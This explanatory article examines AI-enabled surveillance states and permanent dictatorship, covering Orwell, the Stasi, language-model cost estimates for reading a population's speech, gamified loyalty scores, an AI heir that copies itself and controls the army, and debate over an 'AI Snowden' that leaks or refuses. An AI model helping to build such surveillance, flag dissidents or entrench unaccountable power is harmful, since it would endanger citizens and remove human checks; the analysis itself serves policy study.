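# AI-enabled surveillance states: the "1984 on steroids" scenario and its gamified version

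## The scenario and how AI changes Orwell's surveillance state

An AI-enabled surveillance state is a government that uses artificial intelligence to watch nearly everyone it rules, send each person propaganda tailored to their views, and reward loyalty and punish dissent. Its full form is a future scenario that people who worry about it sometimes call "1984 on steroids". This popular label has no settled author and refers to George Orwell's *1984* (1949), a novel about Winston Smith, a clerk in a London ruled by a single Party. A newer version of the scenario replaces much of the police work with a game in which citizens earn points for loyal behaviour and pressure friends whose scores are low.

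In an authoritarian regime, voters cannot remove their rulers in free elections, and the courts, press and parliament are too weak to check the rulers' power. A totalitarian regime also tries to control private life and belief. Police have always been able to follow suspects, but this scenario involves mass surveillance, which means collecting and analysing data on a whole population, including people whom nobody suspects.

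### How control works in *1984*

Winston's flat has a telescreen, a metal plaque in the wall that broadcasts Party programmes and transmits sound and pictures back. He can turn it down but not off. The Thought Police, who hunt for disloyal ideas, can connect to any screen whenever they like, and nobody outside knows how often they do. Orwell allows that they might watch everybody all the time, but the system works even if they don't. People live, by habit, "in the assumption that every sound you made was overheard". Winston puts on an expression of quiet optimism before he turns to face the screen. A few watchers can discipline a great many people this way if the penalty is terrible and nobody can tell when the watchers are looking. Milder forms of this are now called chilling effects, in which people hold back from lawful speech or action because someone may be watching, or may punish them.

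The telescreen cannot cover everything, but people also watch and report each other. Winston can write his diary only because an alcove in his room is outside the camera's view. At work he fears the young Party enthusiasts, whom Orwell calls "amateur spies", and later in the novel a neighbour goes to prison because his small daughter reported what he muttered in his sleep. The Party punishes people for their thoughts. Keeping a diary is not illegal, since the country no longer has laws, but Winston expects death for it, or at least twenty-five years in a labour camp.

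The Party also falsifies records. At the Ministry of Truth, Winston rewrites old newspaper articles so that the Party's past statements agree with what happened afterwards, and the originals go into a furnace. Anyone who remembers events differently has no document to point to and is afraid to compare memories with a friend.

Popular use of the label tends to overlook that the Party in the novel mostly ignores the "proles", the working people who make up about 85 percent of the population. Most of them have no telescreen at home. Orwell explains that the Party thinks them harmless, so it watches its own members most closely. Real secret police were also selective, but for a more practical reason.

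### The limit on past police states

The usual real-world comparison is the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. By 1988 it had a little over 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German federal agency that looked after its files. East Germany had about 16 million people (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), so there was one employee for every 176 inhabitants and one informer for every 85, or one of either for every 57. The informer count is an estimate by historians, and the previous estimate was 174,000. The Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* observes that East Germans could assume colleagues, acquaintances and even relatives were collecting information on them. Like Orwell's characters, they could not be sure when they were being watched, but they were uncertain about the people around them rather than a screen.

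According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's documents, officers assigned informers to particular places, groups and people where they suspected danger, and these were so numerous that surveillance tended towards blanket coverage. An informer also reports only what he happens to hear. The BStU's description of the result as "total surveillance" of East German society therefore seems too strong, if it means that somebody was listening to everyone.

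The work was also slow. Another Stasi-Mediathek entry describes how postal department staff compared envelopes with large boards of wanted names and addresses, and recorded who wrote to whom on alphabetical cards. Couriers took letters to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied them, searched them for valuables and resealed them, or kept them.

By a rough calculation, the Stasi had far too few employees to read everything East Germans wrote and said. Suppose a person writes and says 15,000 words a day. At 250 words a minute, reading a transcript takes an hour, so a full-time reader can cover eight people. If every Stasi employee had done nothing else, they would have covered about 730,000 people, less than 5 percent of the country. Covering everyone would have taken two million readers, or one East German in eight.

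The readers would also have had to be loyal. The Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, whose volume on full-time staff is by the historian Jens Gieseke, explains that the ministry held all its employees, from the kitchen help to the minister, to stricter political standards than other state bodies did. The ministry had to recruit, vet, pay and monitor every additional watcher.

### What language models change

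A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can read, summarise, classify and write, so it can do a crude version of the reader's job. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a July 2026 essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that computers could already track where people went and whom they contacted, but AI can now analyse what they say to each other, which used to take human analysts.

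Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as the smallest unit of text that a model recognises. It can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), so the 15,000 words above come to 20,000 tokens. Take a country of 10 million people:

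- 10 million people × 20,000 tokens = 200 billion tokens a day
- 200 billion tokens at $0.10 per million = $20,000 a day

The ten-cent price started as a round number for illustration, but some small models now sell at exactly that price. In November 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices on his blog, listed three: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember. For East Germany's 16 million people, the bill would be $32,000 a day, or about 35 cents for each person on the Stasi's payroll.

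Other models and services give other totals for the same 10 million people:

| What the state buys | List price | Cost per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by GPT-6 Luna, discounted rate | $0.05 per million tokens | $10,000 | OpenAI |
| Reading by GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Muse Ember | $0.10 per million tokens | $20,000 | Willison |
| Reading by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 per million tokens | $60,000 | Google |
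| Reading by GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 per million tokens | $1.6 million | Willison |
| Transcribing 100 minutes of speech per person | $0.0045 per minute | $4.5 million | OpenAI |

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its previous Luna model by roughly 80 percent, to 20 cents per million tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). In September, the model's successor cost 10 cents (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). So the daily bill for this imaginary country fell from around $200,000 to $20,000 in about two months.

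These sums cover only the input text. Luna's output costs $0.50 per million tokens, so a 100-token verdict on each person adds $500 a day, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each person adds $5,000. The reasoning probably matters. On an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Willison reproduces, Luna scores about 9.5 without reasoning and about 23.5 with a lot of it, while the leading models score above 50. A cheap model may well miss irony or a private code. It would also process each day's text separately, and including the previous nine days each time would multiply the input bill by ten.

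The model leaves out larger problems entirely, starting with how to collect the data. Hardly anyone types 15,000 words a day, so the figure makes sense only if it includes conversation, which somebody has to record and transcribe. At 150 words a minute, 15,000 words is 100 minutes of talk. Transcribing that at OpenAI's list price costs 225 times as much as the reading, as the last row of the table shows. A true telescreen, transcribing all sixteen waking hours, would cost about $43 million a day. A state with its own computers could perhaps do it for much less, but it would still have to install microphones or get into the phones, and find a way around encrypted messages.

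Someone then has to check the results. The system can flag a harmless person as a threat (a false positive) or miss a real threat (a false negative). If it wrongly flags one person in a thousand each day, that is 10,000 harmless people a day in a country of 10 million. At an hour per case, the state needs 1,250 officers just to clear them. It could first have an expensive model reread the flagged cases, which would cost only about $1,600 at $8 per million tokens. But even a better model can't confirm whether a bitter joke about the president was only a joke, because there is no record of who is disloyal to check it against.

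Finally, reading used to be the impossible part of watching everyone and is now about the cheapest, but someone still has to act on what is found. Language models do not make arrests or run prisons, so a regime that cares about a hundred thousand grumblers needs some way of dealing with them.

### The gamified version

A state can address the problem of enforcement by having citizens police each other. Gamification means using points, ranks, badges and competition to steer behaviour outside games. The term became popular around 2010 or 2011, according to the design researcher Sebastian Deterding, who compared the practice to monosodium glutamate because it adds a little game design to make something else more palatable.

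Extra Credits, a YouTube series about game design, applied the idea to politics in a ten-minute episode about Sesame Credit, a Chinese scoring product. The episode came out on 16 December 2015, according to its database entry, TheTVDB's *Propaganda Games* (2018). The video is best treated as a scenario, since the real Sesame Credit was a commercial score from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, not a measure of obedience. In the transcript on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, the narrator asks viewers in China to say whether he has misunderstood, "because I would love to be wrong about it". Britizen, a University of Southampton project inspired by the episode, later called many of the video's possibilities worst cases, imagined when accurate information was hard to get.

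In this scenario, everyone has a public score. Sharing a state news agency's story about the strong economy or buying work shoes raises it, while posting pictures of Tiananmen Square or buying imported Japanese cartoons lowers it. A high score makes it easier to get a loan or travel papers. Penalties such as slower internet or a restricted choice of jobs might follow once the scheme becomes compulsory.

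Under the key rule, low-scoring friends pull a person's score down, and the app displays a map of which friends are doing so. The hosts compare this to having a weak player on the team, whom some people coach and others stop playing with. Both reactions suit the government, because coaching makes friends, classmates and relatives take over re-education, and dropping someone isolates them before their ideas can spread. The game doesn't need anyone to report anything, whereas the Stasi needed officers to recruit informers and read their reports.

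The hosts also think rewards would cause less resentment than punishment, and they cite the online game World of Warcraft as evidence. During its development, players who had played for too long earned experience points at a reduced rate, and they hated it. The company kept the numbers the same but called the reduced rate "normal" and the old normal rate a bonus for being "rested", and the complaints turned into enthusiasm. In the political version, the first volunteers are patriots who enjoy showing off their scores, so the system already looks like fun by the time everyone has to join.

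Someone has to decide which posts are loyal, so social pressure is not quite as "free" as the video says. In 2015 that took many censors or crude keyword lists. Language models now make those judgements at the prices in the table, so in this respect the scenario is more practical today than when the hosts described it.

The psychology is less certain, because the way players respond to bonuses in a game they chose to play is weak evidence of how citizens who need loans would respond to a score. The penalty for having bad friends works only on people who care more about the score than about the friend, and two people can unlink their accounts and keep meeting in private. A public score also encourages preference falsification, in which people, out of fear or for advantage, profess views they do not hold. If everyone knows that praising the economy earns points, the government learns little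 from the praise and could end up with high scores nationwide but little idea of what people think.

### Fear and pleasure

Writers often compare Orwell's novel with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), and the Schneier on Security essay names both men as the nearest precedents for AI surveillance. Orwell's Party rules by fear, while Huxley's World State rules by pleasure. The World State engineers people before birth for their place in society, teaches them slogans in their sleep, and gives them a drug called soma whenever they feel unhappy. Most have no wish to rebel and little to hide, so the state needs to watch them much less.

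The gamified scenario needs Orwell's surveillance even though it resembles Huxley's dystopia, because behaviour must be recorded before it can be scored. It also keeps more of the fear than the video suggests. Refusing a loan to a low scorer and offering one as a reward to a high scorer can be the same policy, just as the two World of Warcraft rates were the same numbers. Whether people experience the policy as a threat or a reward may depend on what they regard as normal, which would have to be studied.

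Both versions rest on four claims:

1. Coverage: AI can watch everyone. The cost calculation supports this for reading text, and much less clearly for collecting it or for judging it correctly.
2. Persuasion: AI can change what people believe, and not only what they are willing to say in public.
3. Conformity through scores: points and rankings can make people enforce loyalty on one another, without a policeman in the room.
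4. Durability: a regime with these tools would last. The extreme form of this claim is stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian regime that survives for centuries or longer because nothing can dislodge it.

A regime could achieve some of these and fail at the rest. The Stasi came much closer to full coverage than its counterparts in most countries, but a crowd of East Germans still stormed its headquarters on 15 January 1990.

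## Scenario arguments: could an AI-equipped dictatorship become permanent?

Better surveillance would probably not have saved East Germany's rulers. Their country was a Soviet satellite, and communist governments collapsed across Eastern Europe in 1989 after Mikhail Gorbachev loosened controls in Moscow. So whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent depends partly on what brings dictatorships down.

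80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a long profile from an organisation that gives careers advice, lists three things that have ended totalitarian regimes so far:

- Foreign rivals. Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge all lost wars.
- Resistance at home, from competing factions or from the public.
- Succession. A harsh leader dies or steps down, and the next one is milder or loses control.

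A dictatorship might become permanent if AI removed the threats that have ended earlier ones, namely foreign rivals, internal resistance and the dictator's death. A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them or threaten them until they gave in. Surveillance and automated weapons could stop a resistance movement while it was still small. A dictator could also leave an AI system in charge, with instructions to continue the regime. Each of these steps is only a possibility, and people who make the argument disagree about which one matters.

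### Why succession may matter most

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers why the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. He leans towards accident rather than anything inherent in totalitarianism. Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so a more cautious Hitler might have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Caplan also points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. This counts against the idea that misery produces revolution.

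In Caplan's account, the change came from the leadership. After Stalin's death, Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. His colleagues later pushed him out, but they did not bring back mass murder, and as they aged they struggled to find reliable veterans of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 they appointed Gorbachev, who was 54. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power after Mao's death in 1976, in effect privatised farming, and moved towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan classes it as authoritarian rather than totalitarian from then on.

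The evidence comes from very few cases. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point, because the governments fell together. He also notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have been quite durable throughout history, even without AI, and he is trying to explain why the extreme ones soften.

His answer is that free countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and for a few generations its future leaders will pick up fewer foreign ideas. But it will also stop learning from other countries, and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian state therefore has to choose between keeping its future leaders loyal and keeping up with its rivals.

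The dilemma disappears if there is no free country to compare with. A single totalitarian world state could stagnate without losing to anyone. Orwell's three warring superstates would also avoid the dilemma, since each would be as miserable as the others. But Caplan thinks that every additional country raises the risk that one will liberalise and make the rest look bad.

Caplan therefore expected better surveillance, such as Orwell's telescreen, to make little difference. It would catch more dissidents, but the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand a year. He thought the people who endangered the regime were "closet sceptics" inside the party. He worried more about brain scans or genetic tests that might expose them, drugs that might make people docile, and life extension, which would let the regime avoid a succession altogether.

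Language models blur this distinction between watching people and reading their minds, because a model that has read everything an official ever wrote might do some of the brain scan's work. Still, the two successions that mattered most suggest that identifying sceptics was only part of the problem. Mao's regime already suspected Deng but, as Caplan points out, Mao did not have him killed. The Soviet leadership could have considered only hardliners in 1985 but did not. A better list of suspects would not obviously have helped in either case, because the leaders did not put holding power above everything else. Caplan also thinks it is still unclear what Gorbachev fully intended, so a screening system would have had to predict views that he may not yet have held.

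Caplan put numbers on the danger, which he defined as a world totalitarian government that emerges within the next 1,000 years and then lasts for 1,000 years or more:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
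| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows and the 5 percent together imply that Caplan saw at most a 20 percent chance of a single world state, since a 25 percent risk under such a state, multiplied by 20 percent, already gives the full 5 percent. His estimate is therefore mainly about world government and hardly at all about surveillance. He admitted that it involved guesswork, and wrote on the blog Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against other global dangers would end in totalitarianism.

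Caplan discusses AI in a footnote, where he responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors. Bostrom had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that, with modern communications, the leading country could not plausibly keep its monopoly on the technology for long enough. Many later writers on AI and dictatorship disagree with him on this point.

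### What AI adds to the argument

Ten years later, AI was central to the argument. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, listed "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The tools Dafoe lists are lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and sensors and digital records that cover almost everything people do. Lie detection is the one relevant to Caplan's worry about closet sceptics. Dafoe was also concerned that if these tools shift power from the public to leaders, a democracy could slide into totalitarianism or become easier to capture.

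Later work added an economic route to permanence. Dafoe (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *AI Governance*, suggests that ordinary workers and liberal institutions did well over the past two centuries partly because the economy and the army needed them, which may stop being true if machines do the work. A general strike, for example, would threaten a government much less if AI ran the factories. This would weaken internal resistance even without surveillance. But it requires far more automation than a system that reads messages, so it belongs to a later stage of the scenario.

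The proposed solution to the problem of succession is an AI system that outlasts the dictator. 80,000 Hours imagines a dictator who gives such a system control of the army, the surveillance network and the state's cyber defences, and orders it to keep pursuing the same goals after his death. Error-correcting software would guard against accidental changes, and the system could copy itself and move to new hardware as old machines wore out. The fullest treatment that 80,000 Hours knows of is a report by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on how artificial general intelligence might lead to "lock-in", in which a society's values or institutions are fixed so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Writers on existential risk, such as Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), take the subject seriously because people stuck under such a regime would have about as little hope of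 a better future as if humanity had gone extinct.

An AI system is easy to copy perfectly, but copying only preserves whatever goals the system actually has. The dictator would first have to give it the goals he wants, which is the unsolved problem of AI alignment, and he could not correct a mistake after his death. He would also have to give it control of the army while he was alive, or trust someone else to do so later. Dictators have generally been wary of giving anyone that much power. An AI heir might solve the problem of succession in principle, but it might also threaten the dictator during his lifetime.

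AI could also ease Caplan's dilemma. A closed country falls behind because it cannot borrow ideas, but 80,000 Hours expects that AI might eventually replace human researchers. A regime with such AI could perhaps keep up with the world without sending anyone abroad, though it would have difficulty getting the technology. North Korea, the best current example of a hermit state, has no significant AI industry, and today's language models are trained on huge collections of text full of the foreign ideas the regime wants to keep out.

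### Amodei's four tools

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay from January 2026, gives the most detailed recent version. Dario Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and he is writing about a future system that he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His fear is that a dictatorship with such a system could repress its own people without limit and then overpower other countries. He describes four tools:

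- Autonomous weapons. Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and also follow every citizen around. Amodei notes that drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous.
- Surveillance. AI could break into most computer systems and make sense of all the messages in them, and of spoken conversations too if the state could plant or take over recording devices. It could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
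- Propaganda. A personal AI agent that knows someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions.
- Strategic advice. A "virtual Bismarck", named after the nineteenth-century German chancellor, could plan diplomacy and war, and work out how to combine the other three.

The propaganda claim has the least evidence behind it. Amodei writes that much more powerful models would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing" many people, perhaps most. His evidence is that some people have already developed delusions or romantic attachments while using chatbots. Those cases show that a model can strongly affect some individuals, many of whom sought out the conversation, but not that a government could make a whole population adopt a belief of its choosing.

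Strategic advice from AI gets less attention but might matter a great deal, because people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news. Caplan partly blames this fear for blunders such as Stalin's refusal to believe that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it could tell the dictator that he was wrong. But a regime that trains its AI to be loyal may inadvertently train it to agree with the dictator even when he is wrong.

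Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible culprits, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He thinks the nightmare "may even be the default outcome" there. Democracies with advanced AI rank second, undemocratic countries that host large data centres third, and AI companies, including by implication his own, fourth.

Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-equipped conqueror, since AI might find hidden submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. A country could also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any obvious moment at which to threaten a nuclear response. Other countries could build their own drones and cyber defences, but only if they had comparable AI. Caplan, in his footnote, expected breakthroughs to spread, but Amodei thinks a small lead might grow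 until nobody can catch up, because each generation of AI can help design the next.

Neither view is proven. In Amodei's account, China was second only to the United States in AI, though several years behind in producing the most advanced chips in quantity. So no country had a monopoly on AI, but the leader had an advantage in chip production, which is harder to copy than an idea. If that advantage compounds, rival countries would no longer be a safeguard against a permanent dictatorship.

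Amodei thinks that even with a balance of power, several autocratic blocs could each hold down their own populations, as in Orwell's novel, because ordinary people would have no powerful AI with which to fight back. Caplan also thinks that world would be stable, but because the elites would have nothing better to compare their country with. If he is right, a regime with perfect control of its streets could still soften because its own leaders lost faith in it, and drones would not prevent that.

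Their remedies also conflict. Amodei wants democracies to withhold chips and chip-making equipment from China, use AI to strengthen their own defences, and perhaps form a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies. At home he would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda, which he thinks existing law may not fully prevent. Caplan would worry about any project that concentrates power internationally in the name of safety, because he sees competition between governments as the main protection against totalitarianism.

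Critics have been harsher. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it strange to build weapons technology for the US government out of fear of China when, as Amodei concedes, Chinese citizens are the most likely to suffer. According to The Decoder, other critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, or point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. These are good reasons to be wary of Amodei's policy advice, which would help his company, but they have less bearing on whether the four tools would work.

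In another version, the surveillance state exists to prevent advanced AI. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures, including one called "1984". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it as a future in which humans run an Orwellian state that permanently stops progress towards superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research. This scenario doesn't require powerful AI. It is closer to Caplan's fear that people will accept a world government, and then a totalitarian one, because they are frightened of some other catastrophe.

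### Officials who refuse, leak or stall

Until now every dictator has needed people to carry out his orders, and people can refuse, leak, or do the job badly on purpose. *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, treats this as a central protection against oppression. It describes five possible futures without giving probabilities, and in the one called "AI-Dystopia", AI removes that protection. Amodei similarly argues that people often have limits to how cruel they are willing to be, and that an AI-enabled autocracy would have none.

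The simplest way for a government to deal with disobedient officials is to replace them with AI. Boaz Barak returned to this idea in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory. He imagines a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", made up of AI agents for the American tax authority that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if the government told them to go after its political opponents.

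A government can also keep its human officials and watch them more closely. Maria Nagawa, a researcher at Stanford, argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot see exactly what they think or do. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems, so leaders can find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

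Nagawa's version looks more practical in the near future. It needs no robots, and it avoids much of the expense of collecting data on a whole country, because officials already do much of their work on government systems. It also targets the group that worried Caplan, since a regime's next leaders are likely to come from inside the state or the party. The Stasi vetted even its kitchen staff, but software can check people every day instead of at intervals. A leader would still face prediction errors, and might purge useful officials who had only made minor complaints.

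Amodei's claim that human reluctance limits repression seems too strong for the worst regimes. By Caplan's count, totalitarian governments staffed by humans killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Stalin and Mao found enough people who were willing, or too frightened to refuse. Reluctance may matter more in a crisis, when a government is losing control and commanders have to decide whether to fire on a crowd. Military leaders have occasionally resisted orders they thought unjust or tyrannical, 80,000 Hours notes, but a drone army would take that decision away from them.

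It would also give enormous power to whoever could instruct the drones. Amodei mainly fears that such weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". A dictator would no longer need a hundred thousand loyal soldiers, but a dozen engineers could be enough to overthrow him.

AI systems do not have to obey every order. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should behave, including a section on avoiding dangerous concentrations of power. Barak, who is affiliated with Harvard and Anthropic's rival OpenAI, shares that aim but thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". He admires what Edward Snowden's leaks did for civil liberties in the United States, but would not want an "AI Snowden" deciding for itself when to publish secrets. He also argues that a model inside a classified facility has only the information its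 users give it, so it may be unable to tell that it is helping with a coup, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour. Finally, he says armed forces will push for models that refuse less because they want systems that follow clear rules.

The objection to an AI Snowden is persuasive against models that leak, but weaker against models that refuse. A model that declines to compile a list of government critics takes no bold action of its own, and "never compile such lists" is a clear and predictable rule. Barak's point about context is harder to answer, because someone could split the job into harmless-looking requests, such as matching names to addresses, and no single request would reveal the purpose. A government could also train or buy a model that would not refuse.

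Barak would rather use AI to strengthen oversight by people. The qualities that make a model a poor moral hero could make it a good inspector. It follows rules predictably, and nobody can hide wrongdoing from it by burying the evidence in paperwork. An agency could also let a model see more secret files than any human inspector, because it could erase the model's memory afterward. Barak wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have access to strong models too, because he thinks legislatures and courts have been much slower than governments to adapt to AI.

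This plan is for countries that still have independent courts and a free press. An AI inspector can discover that the tax office is harassing the opposition, but a judge or a parliament has to act on it. In an established dictatorship, the same inspector would report to the dictator and be very good at finding disloyal officials.

### Putting numbers on permanence

80,000 Hours tries to estimate the overall risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses:

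- 25% chance that AI or other technology makes permanent rule technically possible
- 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use it that way
- 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The result is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0031, or about 0.3 percent. The organisation says it is very uncertain about every one of these numbers. They are not measurements, and the multiplication cannot make them more reliable, but it does show which disagreements matter. For example, changing only the last figure from 5 to 20 percent quadruples the answer:

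| Technically possible | Someone tries | They succeed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.31% (1 in 320) |
| 25% | 25% | 20% | 1.25% (1 in 80) |
| 25% | 75% | 5% | 0.94% (1 in 107) |
| 25% | 75% | 20% | 3.75% (1 in 27) |
| 5% | 25% | 5% | 0.06% (1 in 1,600) |

The first row is 80,000 Hours' own estimate, and the others are illustrations. None of the inputs is absurd, yet the highest result is 60 times the lowest.

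Surveys of AI researchers help a little with the first factor. Dafoe's 2022 chapter cites one in which the median forecast gave broadly human-level AI an 8 percent chance of arriving within one decade, 22 percent within two, and more than 50 percent by 2060. An earlier survey in Dafoe's 2018 agenda gave similar figures, about 10 percent within one decade and 25 percent within two. Dafoe warned at the time that the respondents had no known record of judging probabilities well, and both surveys predate the current generation of models. They also covered when machines would match people, not whether a dictator could use such machines to rule forever. If human-level AI was more likely than not by 2060, then a 25 percent chance over a century suggests that 80,000 Hours thinks permanent rule would take more than human-level AI.

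The second factor looks low. About half the world's countries are autocracies, according to figures from the research institute V-Dem cited by 80,000 Hours, and rulers have gone to great lengths to prolong their rule. Several Chinese emperors drank immortality elixirs, some of which were probably poisonous. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people. If the technology for permanent rule existed, it would be surprising if nobody tried it in a hundred years. A lower figure makes more sense if only one or two governments would have AI good enough to try.

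80,000 Hours set the last factor at 5 percent partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. No totalitarian state has come close to dominating the world permanently, although about a third of humanity lived under communist governments in the mid-1980s. But no state has ever had a large lead in AI, so past failures are weak evidence about one that does. The figure should be much higher if Amodei is right about compounding advantages, but low if Caplan is right that breakthroughs spread quickly.

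Caplan's 5 percent appears in the same profile as another expert's estimate, but he was answering a different question. He estimated the chance that a world government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for another 1,000. Spread evenly, his figure comes to about 0.5 percent per century, and its closeness to 0.3 percent is mostly a coincidence. Caplan expected world government to emerge gradually over several centuries, if at all, so his risk for this century would be lower than the average, while 80,000 Hours attributes most of its estimated risk to AI.

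Both estimates also largely leave out a dictatorship that holds one large country permanently but never conquers another. 80,000 Hours describes a path in which "one country is lost" as its government uses AI to entrench itself at home, possibly with technology it bought, copied or stole. The profile suggests that control of a single powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Yet the third factor in its calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, and Caplan's definition requires a world state.

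## Mathematical models of surveillance and repression

A dictator has to stop his own people from overthrowing him. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of that contest. The models show which assumptions a claim such as "surveillance prevents revolutions" depends on, but they can't predict when a real government will fall.

### Why revolutions come as a surprise

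In September 1977 the CIA concluded that Iran was an island of stability and the Shah's position very secure. Sixteen months later he fled the country. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) collects several failed predictions of this kind. Lenin predicted in Switzerland early in 1917 that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah from exile, privately told his associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest.

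Kuran explains these surprises by preference falsification. Each person in his model has a private opinion of the government and chooses a public one by weighing the rewards of siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of lying. The rewards, such as safety and companionship, grow with the size of the camp, and bigger lies are more unpleasant. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so people don't choose a side in the hope of getting a better government. Someone who dislikes the government will therefore support it in public while the opposition is small, and switch sides once the opposition is large enough. The size at which a person switches is that person's threshold, and the people who hate the government most have the lowest thresholds.

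Take a town of 100 people with these thresholds, before and after the government installs a good surveillance system:

| Number of people | Join once this many are protesting | After surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | Never | Never |

Before surveillance, one person protests and nine others join. Those ten bring out twenty more, and the crowd grows from 30 to 60 to 90. After surveillance, the nine won't join until five people are already protesting, because the police can easily identify everyone in a smaller group. The first person protests and nobody joins. Nobody in the town has changed their mind about the government, and 90 of them would still join a big enough crowd.

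Now suppose four of the nine happen to be in a bread queue when the lone protester starts shouting, and they get carried away and join in. That makes five protesters, so the other five of the nine join and the crowd again grows to 90. Something similar happened in Petrograd in February 1917, when people queuing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and women marching for Women's Day were all on the streets at once, and the monarchy fell within four days.

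In this example, surveillance raises the size of the accident needed from zero people to four. That protection is real, but an outsider can't tell how large it is. Kuran makes the same point with two diagrams. In one, nothing happens unless people come to believe that more than 50 percent of the population supports the opposition, while in the other, 20 percent is enough. Public opposition starts at zero in both, so the two countries would look equally calm.

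Surveillance could also help the police choose whom to arrest, which would be more powerful than frightening the nine. If the police detained the ten people with the lowest thresholds, the next twenty would have nobody to follow, and ten arrests would prevent a protest of 90. An AI system that could identify those ten would therefore be very useful to a ruler.

Kuran also argues that discontent alone cannot start a revolution, since miserable people stay at home if everyone else does. A government that eases repression is in more danger, because it makes joining the opposition less risky. Before the Iranian revolution, the Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts, partly to forestall criticism from US President Jimmy Carter. These measures were popular and helped people discover how many others hated him.

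The model's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because a regime's fall can be attributed to low thresholds and its survival to high ones. Nobody can observe thresholds directly, although indirect survey questions can give some idea of how many people are hiding their views. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who concealed their dislike of communist governments had made those governments look invincible. The account is convincing, but Kuran wrote it after the event. Lustick and Miodownik's *When do institutions suddenly collapse?* tests the theory on simulated populations to investigate why such cascades are possible but rare.

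### Repression before anyone protests

Kuran focuses mostly on what citizens do. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu 2020, published in *International Organization* in 2021) adds a government that plans ahead. It examines preventive repression, which is anything a government does to keep opponents from organising, including monitoring, censorship and early arrests.

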